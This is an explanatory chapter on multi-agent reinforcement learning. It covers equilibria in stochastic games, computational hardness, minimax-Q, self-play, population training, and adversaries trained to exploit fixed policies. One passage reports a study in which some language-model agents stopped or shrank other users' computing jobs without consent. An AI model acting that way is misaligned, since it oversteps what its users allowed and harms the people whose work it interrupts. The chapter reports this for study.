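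Policies that depend on history can add further equilibria. In the version of the game whose patch never runs out, taking is the better choice in any single round. But suppose each forager waits until the other takes, and then takes forever. Continuing to wait is worth 20, while taking is worth 3 immediately and 1 at every later step, for a total of 3 + 9 = 12. Mutual waiting is therefore an equilibrium, though no stationary policy in this one-state game could support it. The folk theorem of repeated games generalizes this result. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its security value.

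### Why Shapley's method does not extend to mixed games

An obvious way to extend Shapley's method is to build the same matrix game in each state but replace its minimax value with each agent's payoff at a Nash equilibrium. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's learning algorithm, Nash-Q, uses this idea.

In the forager game, the calculation can settle on a poor equilibrium. When V is the current guess at the value of a full patch, waiting together is worth 2 + 0.9V to each forager, and the other three payoffs stay as they were. If V starts at 0, waiting together is worth 2, less than the 3 that a lone taker receives, so the only equilibrium of the matrix game is for both to take, and the new guess is 1. Waiting together is then worth 2.9, still less than 3, so the guess stays at 1 and the calculation never finds the better equilibrium, which is worth 20.

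If the initial guess is above 1.11, waiting together is worth more than 3, and the matrix game has three equilibria instead of one. If the foragers always select the best equilibrium, the guess rises to 20. If they always select mutual taking, it falls to 1. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium to select, and if the foragers select different ones, their actions may not form an equilibrium.

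The method is also not a contraction. If it always selects the best equilibrium, one round turns a guess of 1.1 into 1 and a guess of 1.2 into 3.08, so a gap of 0.1 grows to 2.08. This can happen because a small change in the payoffs of a mixed matrix game can make an equilibrium appear or disappear, whereas in a competitive game it moves the value only slightly.

Garrido-Merchán explains that the convergence proof for Nash-Q avoids these problems by making a strong assumption. Either every matrix game that arises during learning must have an outcome that is best for all agents, or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent would lose if the others deviated. The agents must also always select equilibria of that type. No one can check this condition before learning starts, and meeting it doesn't ensure a good result. Mutual taking is a saddle point of every matrix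 game in the forager example, so foragers that always select saddle points satisfy the condition and end up with 1.

In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found an obstacle that remains even if the agents agree on how to select equilibria. In their example, which has a discount factor of 3/4, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. Each player can keep the game in their own state or move it to the other player's state.

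If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send too. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. Player 2 then prefers to keep, which makes player 1 prefer to send again, so no pair of deterministic policies is stable. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Randomness is necessary even though the players never move at the same time and each can see everything the other has done.

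The Q-value of a move is the expected return from making it once and following the equilibrium afterwards. Methods such as Nash-Q estimate these values and derive a policy from them. The table gives the rewards and Q-values in this game, listing player 1's first.

| Move | Rewards | Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 7, 4 |
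| Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Each move is worth 4 to the player making it. A player's two moves must have equal value, because a player randomises only between moves that it values equally. The Q-values therefore don't determine whether to send with probability 5/12 or, say, ½.

A small change to the rewards shows that the Q-values lack the necessary information. If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, player 2 must now send with probability ½ to keep player 1 indifferent, but all eight Q-values stay the same. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with identical Q-values and a different equilibrium, so no rule that derives a stationary policy from Q-values alone can be right for both. A rule that also used the values of the states might work, since these differ between the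 two games, but Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that used both in this way.

The calculation never settled on the equilibrium's values in the example. In games of this type, it instead repeats a finite cycle of policies, which is provably an equilibrium itself if the rule for selecting equilibria maximises the total payoff. The agents have to follow the cycle in step with one another. In tests on random games with simultaneous moves, there were 26% of the largest games in which none of eight selection rules found a stationary equilibrium, but the rule that maximises the total payoff reached a stable cycle about 99% of the time.

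### Correlated equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the agents randomise separately. If they observe a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, they can coordinate their random choices and sometimes all do better. A standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
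| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, for a combined payoff of 9. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3, and the combined payoff averages 9.33. Garrido-Merchán adds a mediator that draws a pair of actions at random and tells each driver only their own recommended action. The mediator draws the pair in which both swerve with probability 1/2, and each of the two pairs in which only one swerves with probability 1/4.

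A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Swerving and going straight then both earn 4.67 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, more than in any Nash equilibrium.

This is a correlated equilibrium, defined as a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent can gain by departing from a recommendation after seeing it. In symbols, for every agent i and every function φ that replaces each recommended action with some action,

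E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff.

A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by deciding, before it sees its recommendation, to play one fixed action instead. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three symbols at random and recommends it to both players. If both obey, they always tie and earn 0. A player that opts out and always plays the same symbol also averages 0, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other player was told the same and can therefore win by switching to paper.

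Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two broader types are much easier to compute in matrix games, because they are described by linear inequalities and linear programming can find a solution quickly. But the agents need a common signal whenever they act, and separately owned robots or trading programs may not have one.

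### What is hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for a matrix game with two players. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts at one end point in a huge graph has to stop at another. Computer scientists widely believe no efficient method can solve them. A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a mixed stochastic game is at least as hard.

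In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game, the mediator's recommendations depend only on the current state, and no agent can raise its expected return by ignoring the mediator in every state and following its own policy. Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games, but Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that even approximating a stationary one in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard. The result holds even with only two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error.

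Turn-taking matters to the proof because, if only one player has a choice in each state, the mediator has no simultaneous choices to coordinate. A coarse correlated equilibrium then amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. This left open whether the problem is easier in games where correlation makes a difference.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) answered the question for games in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions. The proof builds a game whose states represent the wires of a logic circuit. One player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller's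 incentives depend on which state comes next. The rewards and transitions force the players' action probabilities to obey the rules of the circuit, so anyone who could find an equilibrium could also solve the circuit.

Both hardness results are unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every starting state. If it only has to hold on average over the starting states, hardness for a fixed margin of error depends on an unproved conjecture.

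The problem becomes tractable if the recommendations can depend on more than the current state.

| What the recommendations depend on | Difficulty of computing a coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Current state only | PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns or with one player in control of all transitions |
| Current state and number of steps so far | Polynomial time |
| Whole history of play | Polynomial time |
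| Current state and a random signal drawn once at the start | Polynomial time if one player controls all transitions |

With a step counter, one can work backwards from the last step, where the agents face a separate matrix game in each state. Linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of each game. The values of these equilibria determine the matrix games of the step before, and so on back to the start. If the game has no last step, one can cut it off when the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards after step 46 make up less than 1% of the largest possible return. Working backwards does not make Nash equilibria tractable, because finding one for the matrix game at each step would still be PPAD-hard.

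Working backwards may also find a poor equilibrium. In the forager game, if nothing follows the last step, both foragers take at that step. One step earlier, waiting together is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to each forager, so taking alone is again better, at 3. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so both foragers take at the first step and each earn 1.

Agents that do not know the game must also explore it to learn such an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first method that learns recommendations depending only on the state and the step without needing exponentially more experience as the number of agents grows. The method requires the agents to share a source of randomness.

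### Agents that cannot carry out every policy

The existence results above assume that each agent can carry out any policy. Bowling and Veloso showed that an equilibrium may not exist when agents are limited to certain policies. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if the players cannot randomise, for the same reason that matching pennies has none.

A matrix game always has an equilibrium if each player's set of available policies is closed and convex (convex means that any weighted average of two available policies is also available). Bowling and Veloso found a competitive game with three states that meets this condition but has no equilibrium. Each player must use the same action probabilities in all three states. In the first state, the column player chooses left or right, which almost always leads to the state of that name. The players then choose actions, receive a payoff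 and return to the first state.

A column player that goes left half the time must therefore also choose left half the time after it arrives, and mixing in both places earns it less reward than never mixing. Its best response is to always choose left if the row player chooses "up" less than half the time, and to always choose right if the row player does so more than half the time. If the row player chooses "up" exactly half the time, always choosing left and always choosing right are both best responses, but mixing them is not. So only deterministic policies could form an equilibrium, and none of the four deterministic pairs does.

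Fink had remarked that his proof also covered players confined to any closed convex set of policies, but this counterexample shows that the remark is too broad. Bowling and Veloso proved that discounted games still have equilibria if each agent can choose its action probabilities separately in each state, from a convex set for that state. An agent that must try every action with some minimum probability meets this condition. A neural network usually doesn't, because changing one of its weights can alter its behaviour in many states at once.

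The restriction matters for training because agents that learn best responses to one another can settle only at an equilibrium, and will keep changing if there is none. A policy with the best worst-case outcome can exist even when an equilibrium does not. In the three-state game, each player has such a policy, though the two policies do not form an equilibrium.

### Choosing between a guarantee and an equilibrium

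A designer should aim for a guarantee when the other agents are outside their control and hard to predict, especially when an opponent may be looking for weaknesses. A guarantee is also the natural goal in a two-player competitive game, where the equilibrium policies are exactly those with the best guarantee. In a mixed game, it can mean giving up a lot of reward to protect against partners that would hurt themselves to cause harm. For example, a forager that always takes is sure of 1 but gives up the chance of 20, to guard against a partner that would rather take than earn 20.

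An equilibrium is a sensible target when one designer sets all the policies, or when a shared convention gives each agent good reason to expect the others to play their equilibrium policies. The designer should then specify which equilibrium is the target and the return each agent gets from it. A correlated equilibrium is suitable only if the agents will still receive the common signal after training.

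Many cases lie between these two, because the designer has some idea of how the others will behave but cannot be sure. Suppose a forager's partner has probability b of being one that always waits, and is otherwise one that always takes. Waiting returns 20b on average and taking returns 1 + 2b, so waiting is better if b is more than 1/18 (about 6%). A designer who wants the highest average return should therefore accept a large risk of meeting a taker, while one who must avoid a return of 0 should choose the guaranteed return from taking.

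## Training agents that each have their own reward

Shapley's method computes the value of a two-player competitive game from known rewards and transition probabilities. Agents usually aren't given either and have to learn by playing. The main training methods differ in what information an agent gets about the others during training and which opponents it plays against. Some methods are proven to converge, but only for certain classes of game or under idealised conditions.

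### Minimax-Q

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action earns the reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

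Littman adapted this rule to two-player competitive games by making two changes. The table has an entry for every combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o, and the maximum gives way to the value of a matrix game, as in Shapley's operator:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a, o) + α[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a)Q(s, a, o)

Linear programming finds the best action probabilities π, which become the agent's policy in state s. In the two-state game of the previous section, suppose α is 0.1 and player 1 wins a round of matching pennies. If its estimates were 0 for that pair of actions and 5 for V(1), the new estimate for that pair is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) = 0.55, which is closer to the true value of 5.74.

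Minimax-Q requires the agent to see the state and the opponent's actions. It converges to the true values of any finite two-player competitive game if the players keep trying every combination of actions in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Garrido-Merchán notes that the proof came in 1999, five years after the algorithm.

Littman tested minimax-Q on his grid soccer game. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, each for a million steps. In each pair, one policy trained against a random player and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. He then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

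| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written program | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Challenger trained against the policy | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy that Q-learning produced by playing another Q-learner is the best on the first two rows, but it never won a game against its challenger. Q-learning finds deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with their challengers but did worse, which Littman attributed to training that had not yet converged.

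A policy that protects against the strongest opponent gives up some reward when the actual opponent is weak. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that minimax-Q plays its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. In Littman's test against the random player, a Q-learner completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while a minimax-Q policy completed 6,500. Both had been trained against that player, and both won over 99% of their games, so the Q-learner scored far more often.

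### Independent learners and non-stationarity

The simplest approach to any stochastic game is to give each agent its own single-agent learning method and let it treat the others as part of the environment. With Q-learning, agent i's update is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′)].

An agent using Q-learning needs to observe only the state and its own actions and rewards, and its Q-table does not grow when more agents join. While the other agents follow fixed policies that depend on the state, it faces a Markov decision process, and Q-learning converges to a best response under the usual conditions.

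The guarantee no longer holds once the other agents learn too, because agent i's environment is then non-stationary. Wong and colleagues call this a moving-target problem, since the best policy changes whenever the other agents' policies do. More data may not help, because the values that the agent is trying to estimate keep changing. Stored experience also becomes misleading, because it was collected while the others followed policies they no longer use.

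In the forager game, the result of training can depend heavily on the agents' initial policies. Suppose both foragers start by exploring at random, so each waits with probability ½. Taking is then worth 2 on average, while waiting once and taking afterwards is worth 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.9. Both foragers learn to take more often, which makes waiting even less attractive to the other, and they end up with a return of 1 each. If they instead start by waiting 60% of the time, always waiting is worth 2.6 and taking is worth 2.2, so the same learning process leads them towards the equilibrium worth 20.

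The problem remains when agents share a reward. In a team game that Garrido-Merchán analyses, two agents each choose one of three actions. They score 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and every other combination scores 0. Against a partner that still explores at random, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Independent learners therefore settle on the third action and score 4, although they could score 10. One remedy is to raise estimates faster than they are lowered, because a bad outcome may reflect only the partner's exploration.

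Some classes of game have convergence guarantees for independent learners. In a potential game, a single function rises or falls by the same amount as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Team games are potential games in which this function is the shared return. Independent policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust action probabilities to raise the return, converge to a Nash equilibrium in potential games, though not necessarily to the best one. They can also converge in two-player competitive games if one player learns much more slowly than the other. No such result exists for mixed games in general.

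### Critics that see every agent's actions

Many deep reinforcement learning methods train two networks for each agent: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use information that the agent will not have later. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this fact. Each agent's critic takes as input the observations x and actions of all n agents. Training moves its estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) towards

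rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′),

where each aⱼ′ is the action that agent j's policy would choose next. The actor sees only its own observation and shifts its action in the direction that raises Qᵢ while the others' actions stay the same. Because every agent has a critic for its own reward, the method applies to team, competitive and mixed games alike.

Suppose that both foragers always wait, and then forager 2 starts to take with probability 0.1 while forager 1 keeps waiting. An independent learner's correct estimate for waiting falls from 20 to about 9.5. A critic that sees both actions keeps four estimates for a full patch, one for each pair of actions. Three of them stay correct, because the game ends as soon as anyone takes. The fourth, for waiting together, must still fall from 20 to about 10.5, because it includes future rewards, which depend on what forager 2 does next. Seeing all the actions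 removes one source of confusion, but the agents' policies still change.

Garrido-Merchán lists centralised critics as a heuristic without a convergence guarantee. They also require access to every agent's observations and actions during training. A developer who controls the whole simulation has that access, but a firm whose trading agent will face competitors' agents does not, unless it trains against its own substitutes for them.

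### Self-play

The easiest way to get substitute opponents is to copy the agent. Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of its own policy, which supplies opponents at about its own level without human data.

An agent's return curve during such training is a poor measure of its strength. When two identical copies play a symmetric competitive game, their average return is zero whether they play badly or well. If the agents differ, one agent's return may rise because it has improved or because the other has become worse.

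Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which play deteriorates while the return stays at about zero. Two learners play rock-paper-scissors, and each gradually shifts probability towards the moves that have done best so far. They start near the equilibrium, with one playing rock with probability 0.4. After 2,000 steps that probability is 0.138, and both policies are much further from the equilibrium.

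A still simpler game shows why smaller learning steps do not help. Player 1 chooses a number x and receives xy, while player 2 chooses y and receives −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player repeatedly moves a small step η in the direction that raises its own reward, then

x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx.

Each update multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + η². The players therefore spiral outwards for any η above zero. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = y = 1, the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. To prevent this, both players can take a trial step, work out the best direction from there, and apply it at the original point. The distance then shrinks to 0.52 in 200 steps.

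An older remedy is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. The average converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player competitive games and in one-shot potential games. This guarantee applies to the average, so it is lost if only the last policy is saved. In Garrido-Merchán's run of matching pennies, each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time after 20,000 rounds, but the policy in any single round was deterministic, so an opponent who knew the policy could win every time.

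Competitive self-play gives a policy more practice in situations it handles badly than training with shared rewards does. Suppose that a policy plays badly in some rare situation and loses 10 points of reward as a result. In a competitive game, the other player gains 10 by causing that situation, so it learns to cause it often, and the policy can learn to handle it. In a team game, the other player also loses 10, so it learns to avoid the situation, and the policy gets little practice. The pair can then earn a high return together but fail with an unfamiliar partner who does not know what to avoid. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing for this with cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs.

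Even in a competitive game, self-play exposes only the weaknesses that the current opponent finds. An agent can also forget how to beat a strategy that its opponents have stopped using.

### Populations of opponents

Population methods keep old policies as opponents. The best-known general scheme is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average returns in a payoff table.
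2. Treat the table as a matrix game in which each player's actions are whole policies, and solve it, for example for a Nash equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy as a best response to that solution.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a population containing only "always rock" is paper. Once paper is added, it is the solution of the enlarged table, and the best response to it is scissors. With all three in the population, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the general result for double oracle, the exact method that PSRO builds on: when neither player's best response adds anything new, the solution of the small game also solves the full one.

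As Murphy explains, PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium if it solves each table exactly and finds exact best responses. Deep reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and each takes a full training run. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds that many games need a mixture of a large number of deterministic policies, so the population may have to become large. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant called joint PSRO for mixed games with many players, where it is hard to find a Nash equilibrium even for the table.

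In league training, agents in the population have different roles. Main agents play against themselves and all earlier policies, main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole population. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, and released an 888-by-888 payoff table from it.

Researchers disagree about whether these more elaborate methods are worth using. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven deep learning methods on five two-player competitive games with hidden information, such as liar's dice and a form of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. The games were small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and a deep version of fictitious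 play did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods in ordinary self-play.

The successful methods are not quite the naive learners that spiral away from equilibrium. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy π to maximise

E[q(a)] − αKL(π, ρ) − (1/η)KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of an action, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first penalty, weighted by α (not a learning rate here), keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, such as choosing actions at random. The second keeps it close to the current policy πₜ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is more widely used, has terms with similar effects. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have underrated such methods because they gave too little weight to the first penalty, which rarely needs to be as strong in single-agent problems.

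### Exploiters in a fighting game

Computing exact exploitability is infeasible in a game played from screen images, but one can train a new opponent against a frozen policy, as Littman did. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on the video game Street Fighter II, first published with Wenzhe Li and colleagues in 2024. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu, and saw only images of the screen.

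The experiment compared five methods, all built on PPO: independent learning, independent learning with one player learning more slowly than the other, fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training. Every run started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. For each method, the experimenters froze the policy with the highest Elo rating, a measure of strength based on wins and losses against the other policies. They then trained a new PPO agent, the exploiter, against the frozen policy until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for policies on the left and right side of the screen, with exploiter win rates averaged over three runs.

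| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

An unexploitable policy would have limited its exploiter to a win rate of about 50%. The starting policy, which had played only against the built-in opponent, lost 99% of the time on both sides, so training against other learners helped at most a little. Human testers also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive crouch and well-timed low kicks.

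The best left-side league policy lost 94% of the time to a new opponent trained specifically against it. Its Elo rating is nonetheless 518 points higher than that of the best right-side independent learner, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 95%. Elo ratings measure success against the existing population, so a policy can rate very highly and still lose to a strategy that no member of the population uses.

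The experiment's design limits what can be concluded about the methods. The exploiters faced single policies, whereas the guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO concern mixtures of many policies. The training reward was also not strictly competitive. By default it counted damage dealt three times as heavily as damage received, so when two fighters exchanged equal blows of 10 points, each gained 3 × 10 − 10 = 20 before scaling. The agents therefore trained on a mixed game, but the exploiter test scored them on a competitive one, winning the fight. League training also ran for about fourteen times as many steps as independent learning, so the ratings do not show which method learns more from the same amount of experience.

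### What separate rewards can cost a group

Exploitability matters less in a mixed game, where agents may do badly even when none is trying to defeat another. Leibo and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training independent deep Q-learners in sequential social dilemmas. In their fruit-gathering game, an agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed its rival. The agents learned to fire more often when fruit was scarce, although firing itself earned no reward.

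A more recent paper, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), compares separate agents with a single agent that acts for everyone, using 77 scenarios in which several users share a limited resource. The agents were off-the-shelf language models that were prompted but not trained in these games, and they worked from users' requests instead of numerical rewards. In one condition, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In another, a single coordinator received all the requests.

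In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator running the same model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and the Sonnet 5 teams 2%. The gap between teams and coordinators was smaller when four programmers' agents had to merge software fixes before a deadline. There, the Opus 5 teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%, while the Sonnet 5 figures were 78% and 93%.

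Large teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a better total could leave individual users worse off.

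The coordinator also has everyone's information in one place, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conflicting goals. In a clinic where urgent patients needed appointments, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in a single call, the success rates were 93% and 97%, so most of that model's gap came from scattered information. For Opus 5, the gap was 14 points with scattered facts and 12 without.

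Some simple changes closed the gap. The Opus 5 clinic teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, after receiving instructions to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. In the computing environment, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value lifted the Claude teams above the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. These changes depend on someone having authority over the whole group, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that agents belonging to different people may meet where nobody has that authority.

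## Adding an adversary to the game

In a team game, an agent that lowers another's return lowers its own by the same amount. Such a game can describe a teammate that breaks down or plays badly, but not an agent that gains from another's loss. With separate rewards, one agent's reward can rise when another's falls. The first agent then has an incentive to harm the second, and it can learn how through ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers call the agent under test the victim and the agent trained to make it fail the adversary.

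We can add an adversary to the forager game by changing only forager 2's reward, setting it to the negative of forager 1's. The patch and the actions stay the same. If forager 1 always waits, forager 2 now does best by taking at the first step, which reduces forager 1's return from 20 to 0.

Modeling the hostile forager in the transition function as a fixed chance that the patch fails would be inadequate, because a retrained victim would face only the old attack. It might then look safe even though a new attack would defeat it.

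### What a threat model specifies

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveyed 57 papers on attacks against trained agents and defences against them, and sorted the attacks by what the attacker manipulates. Some attackers alter the victim's actions, its observations or the messages between agents. Others send misleading messages, or act in the shared environment so that the victim meets situations it handles badly, which produces what Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples. An ordinary participant could send these messages or take these actions, so a stochastic game can describe both kinds of attack directly.

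The modeller first chooses which agent the adversary controls. This is usually the opponent in a two-player game, but it may be any member of a team. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the attacker pick one team member at the start of an episode and choose all of that member's actions until the end.

Adversaries also differ in what they know about the victim. A white-box attacker can read the victim's network, while a black-box attacker can only observe the victim's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access with unlimited trials. This is realistic for a competitor who can buy the same robot and practise against it, but it overstates the access of a pedestrian who meets a car only once.

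The victim may be fixed or keep learning. Gleave and colleagues assume a fixed victim because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. If the victim learns during the attack, its policy changes while the adversary trains, which creates all the difficulties of simultaneous learning.

### Attacking a fixed policy is a single-agent problem

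Let α stand for the adversary and ν for the victim, whose policy πν stays fixed. Like any agent whose companions have fixed policies, the adversary then faces a Markov decision process. Averaging over the victim's actions gives the transition probabilities Pα, as before, and also the rewards:

R′α(s, aα) = Σ πν(aν | s) Rα(s, aα, aν)

An optimal policy for this process is a best response to the victim, under whatever reward the modeller gave the adversary.

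A worst-case adversary therefore always exists in a finite game, and it need not randomise even if the victim does. The adversary can use any single-agent learning method. It usually has to learn because it does not know πν and so cannot calculate Pα, even if it knows the rules of the game. If the victim has memory that the adversary cannot see, the adversary may need memory too.

The two-state game used earlier to illustrate Shapley's method makes a convenient test. The victim is player 1, which chooses its first action with probability 0.8 in both states. In state 0, the victim averages 0.6 if the adversary shows heads and −0.6 if it shows tails. In state 1, the victim averages 0.4 against the adversary's first action and 2.2 against its second. The adversary's choices do not affect where play goes next, so an adversary whose reward is the negative of the victim's simply picks the lower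 number in each state. The victim's values are then

V(0) = −0.6 + 0.9V(1)

V(1) = 0.4 + 0.9V(0),

which gives V(0) ≈ −1.263, the worst case reported earlier for this policy.

### Exploitability, and why a trained adversary only bounds it

The exploitability of a policy π is the gap between the return its player could guarantee and the return π earns against its worst-case opponent:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over α of U(π, α)

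Here U(π, α) is the victim's expected return and v* is its security value. In the example, v* is 4.737, which gives the exploitability of 6 found earlier.

In a large game, v* is usually unknown. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do without it in two-player competitive games by testing a policy for each player and adding the two losses. The players' security values sum to zero, so they cancel. Suppose player 2 chooses its first action with probability 0.25 in both states. A best response to that policy earns player 1 a return of 13.289, and a best response to player 1's policy holds player 1 to −1.263. The two losses therefore add up to 14.55, an average of about 7.28 per player.

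The minimum over α is harder to avoid. An exact best response requires going through the whole game, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. An evaluator therefore trains an adversary α̂ and measures the victim's return against it. No adversary can push the victim below its minimum, so

v* − U(π, α̂) ≤ exploitability(π).

Training an adversary gives a lower bound on how much a policy can lose, but a stronger adversary might make it lose more. Suppose an adversary in the two-state game has learned to show tails in state 0 but still acts at random in state 1. The victim's return against it is 3, so an evaluator who stopped training the adversary at this point would report an exploitability of 1.74 instead of 6.

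Timbers and colleagues measured how large this shortfall can be. They trained an adversary that combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and ran it against three simple two-player Texas hold'em policies whose exact losses they could calculate. The table compares the adversary with an older method, local best response, which uses a hand-written rule to value poker positions. Losses are in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per game, summed over the two seats.

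| Policy under test | Exact loss | Found by the trained adversary | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained adversary missed almost a third of the loss of a policy that always calls, and the hand-written rule missed over a third of the loss of random play. Every figure is a lower bound, so the best estimate is the largest loss that any method finds. It is therefore worth running several different methods.

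Results against ordinary opponents can understate a weakness much more. In Leduc, a small poker game, a program that computes near-equilibrium play beat a trained agent by 0.72 per game. An adversary trained against that agent won about 2.2 per game, averaged over the two seats. Like minimax-Q, the near-equilibrium program does not specifically target one agent's mistakes.

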